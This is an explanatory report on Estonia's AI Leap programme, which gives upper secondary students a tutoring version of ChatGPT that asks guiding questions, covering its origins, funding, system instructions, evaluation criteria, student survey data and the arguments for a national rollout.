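# Estonia's national rollout of a school version of ChatGPT

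## What Estonia gave its students, and how the programme came about

AI Leap (*TI-Hüpe* in Estonian) is Estonia's national programme for artificial intelligence in schools. In late January 2026 the foundation behind it opened a school version of ChatGPT, the chatbot of the American company OpenAI, to the country's 10th and 11th graders, about 20,000 students aged roughly 16 to 18. It is free for students, with the cost shared by the Estonian state and private donors. According to a case study published by Apolitical, a learning network for public servants, upper secondary teachers had already had free access to the premium versions of ChatGPT and Google's competing chatbot, Gemini, since August 2025. If a student requests an essay on the Greek gods, the school version first replies with a question about what the essay is for, while ordinary ChatGPT simply writes the essay.

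Such chatbots run on a large language model, a program that has learned from a huge body of text to predict what comes next in a passage. The model writes a reply by repeating that prediction, a word or part of a word at a time, and its developer trains it further so that it answers questions instead of continuing them. This process does not guarantee that a fluent sentence is true. Laura Kalda, AI Leap's chief operations officer, told an Irish parliamentary committee that the foundation cannot promise full accuracy and tells students to check the answers themselves, as the Irish Examiner reported in *Oireachtas committee hears how Estonian schools use AI app*. A chatbot's operator can also add system instructions, which are text placed before every conversation to set how the model should behave. Depending on these instructions, the same model can give a student a finished essay or ask the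 student questions about it.

The learning app runs on ChatGPT Edu, OpenAI's edition of ChatGPT for educational institutions. OpenAI (2025) says this edition offers the company's latest models, has stronger security and controls, and complies with the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. It names Oxford, Harvard and the California State University system among the users. These features make ChatGPT Edu more a licence for institutions than a tutor. The Estonian education ministry, researchers at local universities and OpenAI later developed the tutoring behaviour, according to GovInsider's *Estonia exercises sovereignty in its ministry-led AI movement for schools*, an interview with the foundation's head, Ivo Visak.

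Estonian children spend grades 1 to 9 in basic school, after which they can attend upper secondary school (grades 10 to 12) or a vocational school. In autumn 2025, vocational schools opened their first four-year courses that combine a trade with a full load of general subjects. Daily Baltic's *Nearly 14,700 Estonian pupils start first grade this year* (2026) reports about 160,000 students in general schools and more than 26,000 in vocational education. The 20,000 students in AI Leap's first year were thus about one in eight of those in general schools.

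### Tiger Leap and the promise of February 2025

The name AI Leap refers to Tiger Leap, a programme of the 1990s (OpenAI dates it to 1996) that put computers and internet access into every Estonian school. Estonian officials credit Tiger Leap with starting the country's digital state, and President Alar Karis invoked it when he launched AI Leap. Tiger Leap gave schools computers they did not have. By 2025, however, between 64 and 90 percent of Estonian students were already using commercial AI tools for schoolwork, according to figures repeated by Apolitical, so AI Leap was offering an alternative to tools students already had.

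The ministry set up an advisory council on AI in 2024, before the president's initiative, according to the Estonian Human Development Report's *Smart use of artificial intelligence requires human intelligence* (2026). The public announcement came on 25 February 2025. The Estonian Ministry of Education and Research's *Estonia Announces A Groundbreaking National Initiative* (2025) named the president as initiator and described a joint project of his Digital Council, the ministry and a group of entrepreneurs. It named three of the entrepreneurs: Taavet Hinrikus, Jaan Tallinn and Kaarel Kotkas. GovInsider's *Estonia to roll out free AI tools for school students later this year* identifies them, respectively, as a co-founder of the money-transfer company Wise, a founding engineer of Skype, and the founder of the identity-checking company Veriff. Linnar Viik, one of the original architects of Tiger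 Leap, appeared as a co-founder of the new programme.

The ministry gave 1 September 2025 as the launch date, with 20,000 students and 3,000 teachers in the first year. OpenAI's statement, published the same day as the ministry's, promised access for 10th and 11th graders by September. Further down, the ministry's text was less definite, saying that teacher training would take place by autumn and that students would get the tools after that. A month later, Eurydice's *Estonia* (2025), a notice from the European Union's information network on education systems, said both that a pilot phase would begin on 1 September with teacher training and that 20,000 students would gain access that day. Most readers would have concluded that students would get access in September.

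### Teachers in August, students in January

The AI Leap Foundation was created in spring 2025, mainly to manage the programme at a strategic level. Visak, its chief executive, is a former teacher and school principal. According to its early website, *For Whom and When?*, the foundation planned to test both Gemini and ChatGPT that summer and was still in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. The ministry's plan for the school year, *Key activities in the academic year 2025/2026* (2025), also includes small early trials of the learning app in schools and camps.

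The programme started with teachers, on schedule, in August 2025. The foundation held its opening training on 21 and 22 August, and teachers' accounts became available the same month. The foundation trained two lead teachers from each school to run a learning circle, a group of colleagues who meet regularly to work out how to use AI in their own subjects.

The launch for students was delayed twice. Eesti Elu, a newspaper of the Estonian community in Canada, wrote that rules on minors' data had held up the student tools and that students should expect them in November 2025. The launch was then delayed again because schools still lacked a legal basis for using AI applications in formal teaching, which parliament provided only in December. Meanwhile, about 900 students tried the app between October and December 2025. Apolitical describes their reaction as encouraging, saying they liked being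 asked questions and valued the assurance that their conversations would not train the model. Some also raised concerns about AI's environmental impact.

Students nationwide got access in late January 2026, nearly five months after the original date. The delay gave teachers most of a school term with the technology before their students had the app. Apolitical presents giving teachers access first as deliberate preparation and, in the same passage, calls the missing law a "harder constraint". Both are probably right, since the ministry had always meant to train teachers first, but no plan from February 2025 had students starting five months after teachers.

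A few days before the students' launch, OpenAI (2026) introduced Education for Countries, a programme for governments and university consortia. Its first group included Estonia, Greece, Jordan, Kazakhstan, Slovakia, Trinidad and Tobago, the United Arab Emirates and the conference of Italian university rectors. OpenAI wrote that ChatGPT Edu had reached more than 30,000 students, educators and researchers in Estonia in its first year. That number has little to do with the learning app, because it includes Estonia's public universities, and by 21 January 2026 the only school students who had used the app were those in the early trials.

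### Who runs it and who pays

Karis is the programme's patron. The ministry, with its AI council, is responsible for policy, infrastructure and half of the funding. Companies and individual founders provide the other half, along with expertise. The foundation does the daily work. *A technorealistic approach to AI literacy in Estonian schools* (Markeviciute, 2026) describes how, below the foundation, nine regional managers look after seven educational regions and school principals are responsible for results in their own schools. Researchers at the University of Tartu helped adapt the app and are leading the study of its effects, with Stanford University and OpenAI also taking part.

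The lead private partners are the telecommunications company Telia, Skaala Impact and the Smart Future Fund. Markeviciute lists their contributions in bands of €25,000, €50,000 and €100,000 or more. Smaller firms have also contributed, including the company that runs Ülemiste City, a business district in Tallinn, which gave €3,700. According to that company's statement, the state matches every private euro, up to half of the budget, and keeps paying only as long as the private sector thinks its own share is worth paying. This condition is unusual for a national school programme, since the public funding would also end if donors lost interest.

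OpenAI and Google supply the technology and help adapt it to Estonia. OpenAI promised to provide ChatGPT Edu, programming access to its models and technical support, while Google provides Gemini to teachers. OpenAI announced "cost-effective pricing" but did not give a price. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, was in talks with Estonia in February 2025 and contributed an admiring quotation to the ministry's announcement, but it did not help build the learning app. GovInsider corrected its article on this point in April 2026.

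The size of the budget is less certain than how it is divided. Apolitical gives €4 million for the pilot year, split into equal halves. That is about €200 per eligible student, including teachers' accounts and training. *Estonia expands AI in schools with ChatGPT Edu rollout*, a news item that draws on the Financial Times, gives €3.2 million for the first year and €6 million for 2026. Apolitical may be counting a school year and the news item calendar years, or the €3.2 million may come from an earlier plan. The €4 million is the better figure for 2025/26 because Apolitical ties it to that year and to a definite split.

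Under the matching rule, private backers were to provide half of the €4 million budget, or €2 million. In slides that Visak presented in summer 2026, TI-Hüpe reported private support of "over €1 million" from more than 30 backers. If the state matched €1 million, the two sums together would cover only half of the budget. The private total may have been well over €1 million, some of it may have come as services or after the slides were made, or the programme may have spent less than planned. Until the foundation's accounts confirm the amount, "half private" is better read as the programme's funding rule than as a sum known to have arrived.

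### Counting schools and teachers

Kalda told the Irish committee that joining is voluntary and that the programme had covered 99 percent of upper secondary schools in its first year. According to the foundation's slides, 154 of 156 schools took part. Apolitical mistakenly gives 154 as the total number of such schools in Estonia, which implies that every school joined.

A school can also join without signing up for everything. By May 2026, all 154 had signed agreements for the teachers' version of ChatGPT, and 130 had signed for the students' app. The foundation nevertheless counts the 19,674 students who had been invited as 100 percent. Either the other 24 schools have very few 10th and 11th graders, or the percentage leaves out some of the students it appears to cover. By May, 12,417 of the invited students had opened an account.

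Four figures are in circulation for the number of teachers, mostly because they date from different times and cover different groups. The figure of 3,000, from February 2025, was a forecast of how many teachers the first 20,000 students would have. By autumn the ministry was planning for every upper secondary teacher and had raised its figure to 4,700. Visak's foundation reported about 4,900 participants in spring 2026. By May 2026 it had sent account invitations to 5,174 teachers, which explains the "5,000+" on its slides, although a later slide in the same set gives 4,700. About 4,900 is a fair working number for the programme as it ran, but 5,174 is the better base for calculating the share of teachers who opened an account.

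### The second year

The foundation had planned from the start to widen the programme in autumn 2026. The first students would move up a grade and a new 10th grade would join, so the app would cover all of upper secondary school. Visak told GovInsider that upper secondary schools came first because their flexible curriculum let the foundation test and revise more quickly.

| Group | School year 2025/26 | School year 2026/27 |
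|---|---|---|
| Upper secondary students | Learning app for grades 10 and 11, from late January | Learning app for grades 10 to 12 |
| Upper secondary teachers | Accounts and training, from August | Accounts and training continue |
| Vocational schools | Outside the programme | Students and teachers join |
| Basic schools | Outside the programme | Tools and training for teachers, no student app |

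Vocational schools had to wait a year for two reasons, Visak said in *Kutse- ja põhikoolid ootavad TI-hüpet pikisilmi* (2026), an article in the Estonian teachers' newspaper Õpetajate Leht. The foundation did not know at the start how much it could handle, and vocational schools were only just moving to their four-year courses, which contain far more of the general subjects in which students tend to turn to AI. He knew of no vocational school that did not want to join, and said that some principals had been good-naturedly cross with him for taking so long. Training for the schools' management teams was to begin in September 2026, and monthly seminars for the leaders of their learning circles in November. The vocational centre in Pärnu starts with some experience because it has merged with an upper secondary school for adults that had already spent a year in AI Leap.

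The foundation expected 38,000 additional students, 10,000 of them new 10th graders and 28,000 in vocational schools. Adding the original 20,000 gives 58,000, which the ministry rounds up to 60,000. Markeviciute's total of 48,000 equals the original 20,000 plus the 28,000 vocational students, so it probably leaves out the new 10th graders. These are all planning figures for the number of students entitled to the app. The vocational figure may be slightly high, since Daily Baltic reported in September that a little over 26,000 students were enrolled.

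The largest addition of teachers is in basic schools, with tools and training for up to 15,000 of them. Their students do not get the learning app, now called Iti. Visak told Õpetajate Leht that younger students use AI on a massive scale and that the foundation is aware of it. Kalda said the foundation is holding back because it does not expect children of that age to have the necessary critical thinking skills yet and wants to see an impact study first. According to the newspaper, some people in Estonian education find this too hesitant. Eurydice announced the expansion across general and vocational education in a notice of 13 November 2026. The foundation's plan for the year also includes a more flexible learning app that draws on the Estonian curriculum. In a third year, 2027/28, the foundation plans to make the practices that have worked part of ordinary schooling.

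## How the school version differs from ordinary ChatGPT

The learning app and ordinary ChatGPT both run on OpenAI's models, and most of the difference between them comes from written instructions. A developer can change a chatbot's behavior by training the model further, which changes the numbers that determine its predictions. Writing system instructions for the existing model is cheaper. Public descriptions of the Estonian app mention system instructions but no further training. The app therefore probably has the same knowledge of Greek gods or chemistry as ordinary ChatGPT, but responds differently to students' requests.

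### From chatbot to tutor

Each time a student sends a message, the software gives the model the system instructions along with the conversation so far, so the instructions still apply to the tenth reply. One instruction might read, "If the student requests a finished text, first find out what the assignment is for." This makes the model more likely to ask a guiding question than to write the essay, but it may still write the essay because it was trained to fulfil requests, and an instruction does not erase that training. The developers can only find out how well an instruction works by trying it in many conversations.

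Visak (2025) called the main set of instructions the "master-prompt" in slides he presented in October 2025. Under his plan for the pilot year, the team would write the master-prompt and a test plan, then run a test period and choose among adapted models, and only then open the app to everyone and collect data. The test period ran from mid-October to mid-December 2025 in ten upper secondary schools, according to *AI in education starts with a question, not an answer*, Plantera's blog post for Estonia's e-Governance Academy, which is based on a podcast with Visak. The wording of the master-prompt is not public, and neither is whether it varies by school subject.

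The exact model is also unknown. Plantera writes only that the app runs on "the latest ChatGPT model". The latest model changes whenever OpenAI releases a new one, and a new model may respond to the same instructions with longer replies or fewer questions. The app's behaviour could therefore change between school terms even if nobody in Estonia edits the instructions. Whether the foundation can keep the app on an older model while it tests a newer one is not public either.

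The foundation originally planned to give students a version of Gemini too. Eesti Elu's *Estonia Among the First to Nationally Integrate AI into Schools* reported in 2025 that customised versions of both chatbots were coming. The 2026 slides from TI-Hüpe still list ChatGPT and Gemini learning apps under technical development, but their figures on student use cover only the ChatGPT app.

Since launch, the app has undergone continuous tests against 19 behavioural criteria, and the team adjusts it where it falls short, according to Apolitical. GovInsider reports that an in-house research and development team also revises the system instructions in response to users' feedback. The criteria and the feedback can conflict. For example, a student may complain of too many questions at a point where a criterion requires the app to ask for an explanation, and the team then has to decide which matters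 more. Editing the instructions does not change the model itself, so it does not break the programme's promise that students' conversations will not train the model.

### The essay on the Greek gods

If a student asks ordinary ChatGPT for an essay on the Greek gods, it writes one that the student could hand in without reading. The essay might, for example, open with Zeus's rule on Olympus, give a paragraph each to Athena and Poseidon, and end with the gods' place in Greek religion. The learning app, according to Apolitical, asks what the essay is for and whether the student is short of time.

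Apolitical's example stops there, and the rest of this one is invented. Suppose the student replies that the essay is for a literature class, is due on Friday, and should discuss how the gods resemble people. The app might ask the student to recall myths in which a god acts out of jealousy or pride. The student mentions a myth about Hera. The app asks how Hera behaves like a person in it, and then which other god would make a good contrast. After ten minutes the student has a main claim, two examples and an order for the paragraphs, but still has to write the essay.

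If a student tells the app that an essay is due in an hour, it could write the essay, offer a quick outline or keep asking questions. Accounts differ on how strictly it withholds answers. The Irish Examiner reports that the app is intentionally designed not to give direct answers. Visak described it less strictly to Plantera, saying that it "doesn't really want to give the full answer". In TI-Hüpe's spring 2026 survey, one student wrote that the app gives away no answers at all, while another wrote that it does not give the answer *immediately* and tries to lead the student to the right method. Together, these accounts suggest that the app delays its help and gives it in pieces. The number of questions it asks before explaining something is unpublished, though it matters a great deal to a student who is stuck.

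AI Leap's staff gave the Irish parliamentary committee a second example, about the chemical properties of metals. Here the app asks "What do you already know about this topic?" and whether the student can think of a case in which a metal shows reactivity. This is a harder test of the method than the essay, because a student who asks about metals may lack the information, whereas one who requests an essay wants the app to do work the student could do. Recalling an example will help a student who has studied reactivity, but one who has never met the word needs an explanation before questions can help.

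### What the 19 criteria test

Estonian educational psychologists developed the criteria to check whether the app acts as a good tutor would. Apolitical names five of them, and the other 14 are not public. The table explains what each of the five requires and gives an invented example of each from the essay on the Greek gods.

| Criterion | What the app has to do | Illustration (invented wording) |
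|---|---|---|
| Help with planning | Get the student to set a goal and choose the steps before starting | "Which two gods will you compare, and what do you want to show?" |
| Students catch their own errors | Point to a doubtful passage and leave the correction to the student | "Look again at your second paragraph. How are Zeus and Poseidon related?" |
| Explanation of reasoning | Ask why, even when the answer is correct | "Why do you think Hera punishes the women and not Zeus?" |
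| Reassurance about confusion | Treat being confused as a normal part of learning and keep the student working | "These family trees confuse most people at first. Where did you lose track?" |
| Practice in a new setting | Suggest a different task that needs the same skill | "Could you make the same comparison with two Norse gods?" |

According to Plantera, the app emphasizes three ideas from the psychology of learning: metacognition, beliefs about learning, and active learning strategies. *Scaffolding Metacognition in Programming Education* (2025), which studies students who use AI in programming courses, describes metacognition as "the ability to monitor and regulate one's own thinking" and argues that every exchange with a chatbot demands it. Students have to know what they do not understand to ask a useful question, and they have to judge whether the reply solves their problem before they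 can use it. A chatbot that supplies the solution lets them skip both steps. The paper recommends that AI assistants support planning, monitoring and reflective evaluation, which is close to what the Estonian criteria on planning, errors and reasoning require.

Beliefs about learning are students' ideas of what ability is and what difficulty means. The best-known is the growth mindset, the belief that ability increases with effort and better methods. Visak is concerned about the gap between knowing what a growth mindset is and practising one. A student may define the term correctly in a test and still decide, after failing to solve one equation, that he is bad at mathematics. The reassurance criterion addresses that moment, but a chatbot that reassures too readily may comfort a student who needs to hear that the answer is wrong.

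In active study strategies, students produce something themselves, for example by recalling a fact, explaining a step or solving a new problem. Rereading a finished answer is more passive and can make students feel they understand more than they do. Practice in a new setting shows whether a student has learned a method or only remembers one example.

Visak said these ideas were chosen because Estonia's school system is "very knowledge-heavy". Its students score highest in Europe on PISA, the international tests of 15-year-olds, but he wanted the app to develop their learning skills. Markeviciute says the app also aims to build persistence and the habit of questioning what an AI produces. None of the five public criteria covers that habit, though one of the other 14 may.

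The five public criteria also leave out factual accuracy, which the foundation does not guarantee. An app could do well on planning, reassurance and practice while accepting a wrong date for the Trojan War. The criteria measure only the tutor's side of the conversation, so a well-chosen request for an explanation would pass even if the student closed the app after reading it.

It is not public who or what does the scoring, how often, or what counts as a pass. Teachers or psychologists could read samples of conversations, or another language model could grade them. OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) describes an automated system of the second kind, which the company developed with the University of Tartu and Stanford and is studying in Estonia. One set of programs searches de-identified conversations for "learning moments" and labels features such as engagement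 and error correction. A second set scores each moment on whether the student achieved the goal and how closely the exchange followed good teaching practice, and identifies types of failure. Other graders follow the same student over time. OpenAI does not mention the 19 Estonian criteria, so its system may overlap with the Estonian scoring or be separate from it. In March 2026, the company was still checking its system's validity.

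### Short answers, Estonian replies and helplines

The app keeps its replies short so as not to overload students. This suits the questioning method, since a question at the end of a long explanation is easy to ignore. But a student who needs a full explanation has to get it over several messages. In TI-Hüpe's survey of 182 students, the app scored 3.32 for how easy its answers were to follow and 3.07 for overall satisfaction. The sample is small for a programme of this size, and the effect of short replies cannot be separated from that of the questions.

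According to Apolitical, the app replies only in Estonian except in language lessons. The default makes sense for a national school app, even though the models' Estonian is weaker than their English. But the exception seems to have worked imperfectly. TI-Hüpe's summary of students' criticisms says the Estonian-only default caused confusion when they were learning foreign languages. A student practising German presumably had to get the app to switch languages, or received explanations in Estonian in the middle of an exercise. The foundation may have improved the exception after the survey, or the app may sometimes fail to detect that a conversation belongs to a language lesson.

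The school version also needed separate rules for students in distress. Visak told GovInsider that students tend to use AI tools like diaries and mix schoolwork with personal topics, so an app meant for essays will also receive messages about loneliness or self-harm. General chatbots already have safeguards for users under 18, but their advice can be wrong for Estonia, where students need the emergency number 112 and local youth services rather than the American 911. According to Apolitical, one of two non-negotiable conditions for using the app in schools is that it can recognise warning signs and direct students to Estonian support services.

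In spring 2026, Visak sounded less certain that this work was finished, saying the foundation was "pushing our partners" to think about clear local versions of the safety rules. Some Estonian referrals were probably in place by then, while the deeper safeguards still depended on OpenAI. There are no public figures on how often the app misses a student in distress or mistakes a dark poem for a cry for help. As described, the app responds by giving the student a referral. It does not alert a teacher, and teachers cannot read the conversation without the student's consent.

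### OpenAI's study mode

OpenAI has a similar tutor of its own called study mode, a ChatGPT setting introduced in 2025 that guides users through a problem step by step. OpenAI says study mode runs on custom system instructions that it wrote with teachers, scientists and specialists in teaching methods. The instructions call for scaffolding (support that a tutor gives at first and withdraws as the learner improves), checks for understanding, and guided practice. For a trial with college students, OpenAI prepared two variants that guided students in slightly different ways. Because instructions are quick to rewrite, developers can compare several tutors built on one model.

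Study mode and the Estonian app use the same main technique and differ mostly in who controls the instructions and what they contain. OpenAI writes study mode for users everywhere, whereas the foundation's team can revise the Estonian app after complaints from Estonian schools, test it against criteria from Estonian psychologists, and add local language rules and helplines. Students using ordinary ChatGPT can also switch study mode off as soon as its questions become tiresome. No public description of the Estonian app mentions such a switch, although students can still open ordinary ChatGPT in another window.

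Tutors that rely on instructions lack something that older teaching software has. *Learning Engagement Assistant (LEA)* (2026), a paper presenting a competing AI tutor, compares study mode with programs such as MATHia, a mathematics tutor from the company Carnegie Learning. MATHia keeps a running estimate of which skills a student has mastered, using a method called Bayesian knowledge tracing. Suppose the program thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a student has mastered adding fractions. It assumes that students who have mastered the skill still slip 10 percent of the time, and that those who have not will guess correctly 20 percent of the time. After one correct answer, the new estimate is

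(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) ≈ 0.82,

or 82 percent. The program can then decide whether to give the student more fractions or move on.

Study mode has no such estimate, according to the paper, and no grounding in the material of a particular course. It asks questions because it is instructed to, and it judges what the student knows from the conversation alone. The paper based these ratings on product documentation without testing the software, and it was presenting a rival system, but its description matches OpenAI's own account. The Estonian app probably has the same limitation. OpenAI's graders track individual students over time, but the company presents them as a way to measure learning and does not describe the app using their results to choose its next question.

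### Iti and the promise of more flexibility

By the start of the second school year, the student app was called Iti. Õpetajate Leht used the name on 1 September 2026 without explaining whether the developers had renamed the existing app or built a new one. Iti is most likely the app that students received in January, renamed and still being revised, because TI-Hüpe's slides from that summer list "further development of the learning app" among the plans for 2026/27. The developers may also have replaced the model or redesigned the screens, but there is no public evidence that they started again.

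The slides list two aims for the revision, "more flexible behaviour" and Estonian curricula, without details. The first is probably a response to students who found that the app asked too many questions. Visak had expected this reaction before the launch, when ERR News' *Students may not be interested in using AI developed with state participation* quoted him wondering why anyone would choose a model that asks "annoying questions". Seven mathematics teachers later made a similar point in Kivi's (2026) University of Tartu master's thesis, *TI-Hüppe programmi rakendumine gümnaasiumi matemaatikaõpetajate praktikas*, saying that the app's step-by-step guidance did not always match what students expected or were used to.

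More flexibility could mean that the app answers simple factual questions directly, stops asking questions once a student has made a real attempt, or changes language more readily. These are guesses based on the complaints, as there is no public documentation of what changed for students in autumn 2026. If the app answers sooner, students have less reason to leave it for ordinary ChatGPT, but it also becomes more like ordinary ChatGPT.

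Adding Estonian curricula would change the content of the app's answers as well as their manner. Kivi cites earlier research in which AI solutions to mathematics problems contained errors or used methods other than those taught in class, which can confuse students. An app with access to the Estonian curriculum could use the method a 10th grader is supposed to learn, and it would have some of the course grounding that study mode lacks. AI Leap's staff told the Irish committee that they were already integrating Estonian teaching materials. They could do this by writing curriculum requirements into the system instructions, or by letting the app search a collection of approved materials before it replies. A searchable collection could hold far more, but someone would have to keep it up to date for every subject and grade.

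## The case for giving every student a guided chatbot

AI Leap's leaders point out that most students already used chatbots for schoolwork before the programme began. Commercial chatbots give finished answers, which let students skip the thinking that makes homework worth doing. Because schools can't stop students from using chatbots at home, the leaders argue that the state should offer a better one, train teachers before students get it, and measure the effect. They also argue that unguided use helps strong learners more than weak ones, so every student should have access from the start.

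Apolitical's *AI Leap* sets out most of this reasoning. In July 2025, President Karis gave a shorter version in *You shouldn't be scared of the unknown* (Davies, 2025). He told Davies that people who stop reading and use only a chatbot get "dumber", so schools have to teach students to use chatbots smartly.

### How many students already used chatbots

The best evidence on existing use comes from *Student engagement with AI tools in learning*, for which Granström and Oppi of Tallinn University surveyed 15,631 students in grades 6 to 12 in 2024, before AI Leap existed. In grades 6 to 9, 74.2 percent of students said they used AI tools to support their learning, and in grades 10 to 12, 90.2 percent did. ChatGPT was by far the most common tool, used by 69 percent of the whole sample.

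Ninety-one of about 500 eligible Estonian schools took part, including 39 with upper secondary grades. About three-quarters of the students enrolled in the relevant grades filled in an anonymous questionnaire during a lesson. Chance should have little effect on the results with a sample this large. The schools volunteered, so they may be keener on technology than the rest, but only an enormous bias could raise a share below half to 90 percent.

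A more serious limit is the survey's yes-or-no question, which did not separate students who had tried ChatGPT twice from those who used it every evening. Visak told Plantera that, according to Tallinn University research, around 90 percent of upper secondary students used language models monthly and about 85 percent weekly. The published survey contains no figures on frequency. Visak may have seen unpublished data or treated "yes" answers as monthly use.

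The paper also dates the survey to January and February 2024 in one place, to spring in another and to autumn in a third, which matters because use was growing quickly. Its attitude scores are unreliable too. It reports that responses to the statement that AI makes learning easier averaged 4.49 on a scale from 1 to 5, with a standard deviation (a measure of how widely they spread) of 1.53. The highest possible standard deviation for that average is about 1.33, so either the scale or the standard deviation is wrong. Oppi now has a reason to defend AI Leap because she is its programme head, according to Õpetajate Leht's *Õpetajat aitab heal tasemel tehisaru. Kust aga jookseb selle kasutamisel piir?* (2026), but she and Granström collected the data before the programme existed.

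AI Leap's range of 64 to 90 percent is harder to trace. *AI Leap Estland* (2025), by Expertisenetwerk Bèta Onderwijs, reproduces the website text, which gives no source for either number. The 90 percent figure matches Granström and Oppi's result for grades 10 to 12. The closest published figure to 64 percent is 66 percent, from a survey of 2,481 younger Estonian students by the research network EU Kids Online. The result of a survey from neighbouring Latvia, VIAA's *Pedagogu un izglītojamo aptaujas rezultāti par MI izmantošanu mācību procesā*, falls in between.

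| Students | What counted as use | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Estonia, grades 3 to 9 (EU Kids Online) | Any generative AI in the past month | 66% |
| Estonia, grades 6 to 9 (Granström and Oppi) | AI tools for learning, yes or no | 74.2% |
| Estonia, grades 10 to 12 (Granström and Oppi) | AI tools for learning, yes or no | 90.2% |
| Latvia, grades 4 to 12 and technical schools, 2025 (VIAA) | Has used AI for learning | 81% |

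The range from 64 to 90 percent therefore comes mostly from differences in the students' ages and the question asked, not from disagreement about the same students. Some retellings overlook the age difference. Școala 9's *Poate inteligența artificială să îi facă pe copii mai deștepți?*, for example, applies "up to 90 percent" to all of grades 6 to 12, where the survey's combined figure is about 81 percent. For an app aimed at upper secondary students, 90 percent is the relevant figure, and it had probably risen by the time they got access in January 2026.

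### Why a helpful chatbot may be a poor teacher

Visak was a school principal when ChatGPT arrived, and he and his colleagues noticed students' writing change. "Sometimes it turned better but sometimes it turned weird," he says in *AI can help your children do more than cheat at tests*, a column by Bloomberg's Parmy Olson in the Butler Eagle. Jaan Aru, the University of Tartu computer scientist who leads the research on the app, explains the problem in the same column: "The fact that it is so helpful and pleasant goes against learning." He thinks students learn only when the work is a bit hard. In slides for a talk on AI in education, Aru (2024) compares thinking and effort to muscles, which need training.

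In *Unleashing the power of AI in education*, Aru argues that language models could at last make personal tutoring practical, decades after researchers recognised how well it works. His slides show a student telling a chatbot that he does not understand derivatives, then asking for simpler words and more examples. On this view, the benefit depends on how the conversation goes, which is why AI Leap kept OpenAI's model but changed its instructions.

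Based on Granström and Oppi's counts, about 58 percent of all upper secondary respondents used AI to answer homework questions, and 67 percent used it to come up with ideas. (The paper prints much lower percentages because it divides by the number of boxes ticked.) It is less clear how many students were letting chatbots do the work than how many were using them, because answering a homework question with AI can mean copying the result or getting help with one step.

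When EU Kids Online asked more directly about motives, 61.7 percent of the younger students who used AI said they wanted to save time, and 24.5 percent wanted the tool to complete tasks for them. Delegation was common, but these figures do not show that most students did it. Grant makes a stronger claim in *Estonia Is Fighting Brain Rot -- With Free ChatGPT*, a Wall Street Journal newsletter, writing that educators had noticed most high-school students offloading schoolwork. AI Leap says only that such use "can hinder" critical thinking and focus. Surveys of habits cannot settle whether it does, since they do not show what the same students would have learned without a chatbot.

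### Why the foundation rejects a ban

Visak is impatient with critics who offer no alternative. "How are you going to ban them?" he asked in his interview with Plantera. He said some of today's AI companies may fail, but free Chinese models that run offline on a phone would replace them. Linnar Viik also told the Estonian Ministry of Education and Research at the programme's launch that schools cannot ignore or ban new technologies and should lead their introduction.

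A ban would also be hard to enforce. Birgy Lorenz and Kaspar Kruup warn in the Estonian Human Development Report that software for detecting AI-written text inevitably produces false positives. A school that relied on it would wrongly accuse some students of using AI.

All this makes a strong case against trying to ban chatbots everywhere, but a much weaker one against narrower limits. A teacher can collect phones and have students write an essay by hand in class. A government could also accept that students will use chatbots at home and respond only by training teachers and changing homework, so the failure of bans is not by itself a reason for the state to supply a chatbot.

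### A better tool, with trained teachers

Visak's reason for supplying a guided chatbot is that if Estonia does not steer how students use AI, he told GovInsider, the market and private companies will. A cheaper way to steer students would be to give them a good instruction to type into an ordinary chatbot. Olson describes an English teacher who had her class tell ChatGPT to ask deeper and deeper questions about a novel and give no answers. The app behaves this way by default, so it also reaches students who would never type the instruction, although those students also have the most reason to go back to ordinary ChatGPT.

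Visak foresaw this difficulty. In Eesti Elu's *TI-Hüpe CEO Ivo Visak*, he said students will look for shortcuts as long as grades and test scores matter most. He also said that competing with the tools students use at home would be "a pointless effort". But much of the unguided use happens at home, so the app can reduce it only if students bring better habits home or choose the app there too.

The 90 percent figure shows that students want help from a chatbot, but it cannot settle this, because many of them may want the kind of help that the app withholds. According to Visak (2026), 5,705 students used the app in a month, fewer than half of those who had opened an account.

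The case for training teachers first is easier to make. In a separate survey by Granström and Oppi, 53.2 percent of Estonian teachers said they used AI tools, a far smaller share than among their older students. Teachers were more likely to use the tools if they felt prepared and found them useful, both of which training can change. Years of teaching experience made no significant difference. Karis expects teachers to pass on what they learn, and Visak says the tools will not do much without adults who can guide their use.

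### Equal access from the start

The equality argument covers a gap in money and a gap in skill. In e-Estonia's *AI Leap 2025*, Siim Sikkut, a member of the president's Digital Council who helped launch the programme, emphasises that even if 70 or 80 percent of upper secondary students have tried AI, not everyone can afford it. Free accounts close that gap. AI Leap says students mostly used the free versions of commercial apps, so the gap may have been fairly small, with money affecting the quality of the chatbot more than access to one.

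The gap in skill is harder to close. Apolitical describes students with strong learning skills using AI to push ahead, while weaker students let it replace their own thinking and fall further behind. Lorenz and Kruup agree that AI mainly benefits students who can already direct their own learning, so they want schools to lay the foundations of thinking skills before introducing it. They warn that a hasty introduction will probably do more harm than good where teaching does not require students to think. AI Leap instead hopes to build those skills through the app. Visak's slides from October 2025 say the programme aims to develop young people's self-management, with equal access to the best tools as a means to that end.

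The best reason for starting nationwide is that, if weak learners are most at risk, a programme limited to volunteers would probably miss many of them. But the foundation at first included only upper secondary schools, and students in grades 6 to 9 still have no app, although three-quarters of them were using AI in 2024. The foundation's doubt about these students' critical thinking is reasonable but hard to reconcile with the argument, because it makes weak thinking skills a reason to give the app to a 16-year-old but withhold it from a 15-year-old.

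Equal access has not led to equal use. In Õpetajate Leht's *Tehisaru* (2026), a participant in AI Leap's student programme describes interviewing 22 students and 11 teachers at five upper secondary schools between February and April. The writer was most surprised by how widely the schools differed. In some, people did not even know how to create an account or change a password. Five schools are too few to show how common this was. Visak calls the teachers' learning circles a "big equaliser" because they spread knowledge beyond the most tech-savvy staff, but they can do this only in schools where they work well.

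Universal access also makes the app's effect harder to measure, because the simplest trial compares students who have the app with students who do not, and few students would be without it.

### Intervention or experiment

Visak insists that AI Leap is an intervention in an existing problem, not an experiment to find out what happens when something new is introduced. He told Eesti Elu that students were already involved in academic fraud and losing critical thinking, and that he saw no value in waiting for someone else to solve the problem. If he is right, the fair comparison is between students using the app and students using ordinary ChatGPT, since few students would otherwise use no AI at all.

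Sikkut called AI Leap "in many ways, an experimental program" and offered Estonia as "a sort of testbed" for new learning applications. Visak compared the work to building a plane in flight. The program is meant as an intervention, but it is also an experiment, because Estonia opened the app to a whole age group before anyone knew how it would affect learning. Doctors test new treatments because of similar uncertainty, since even a treatment for a real illness can fail or do harm.

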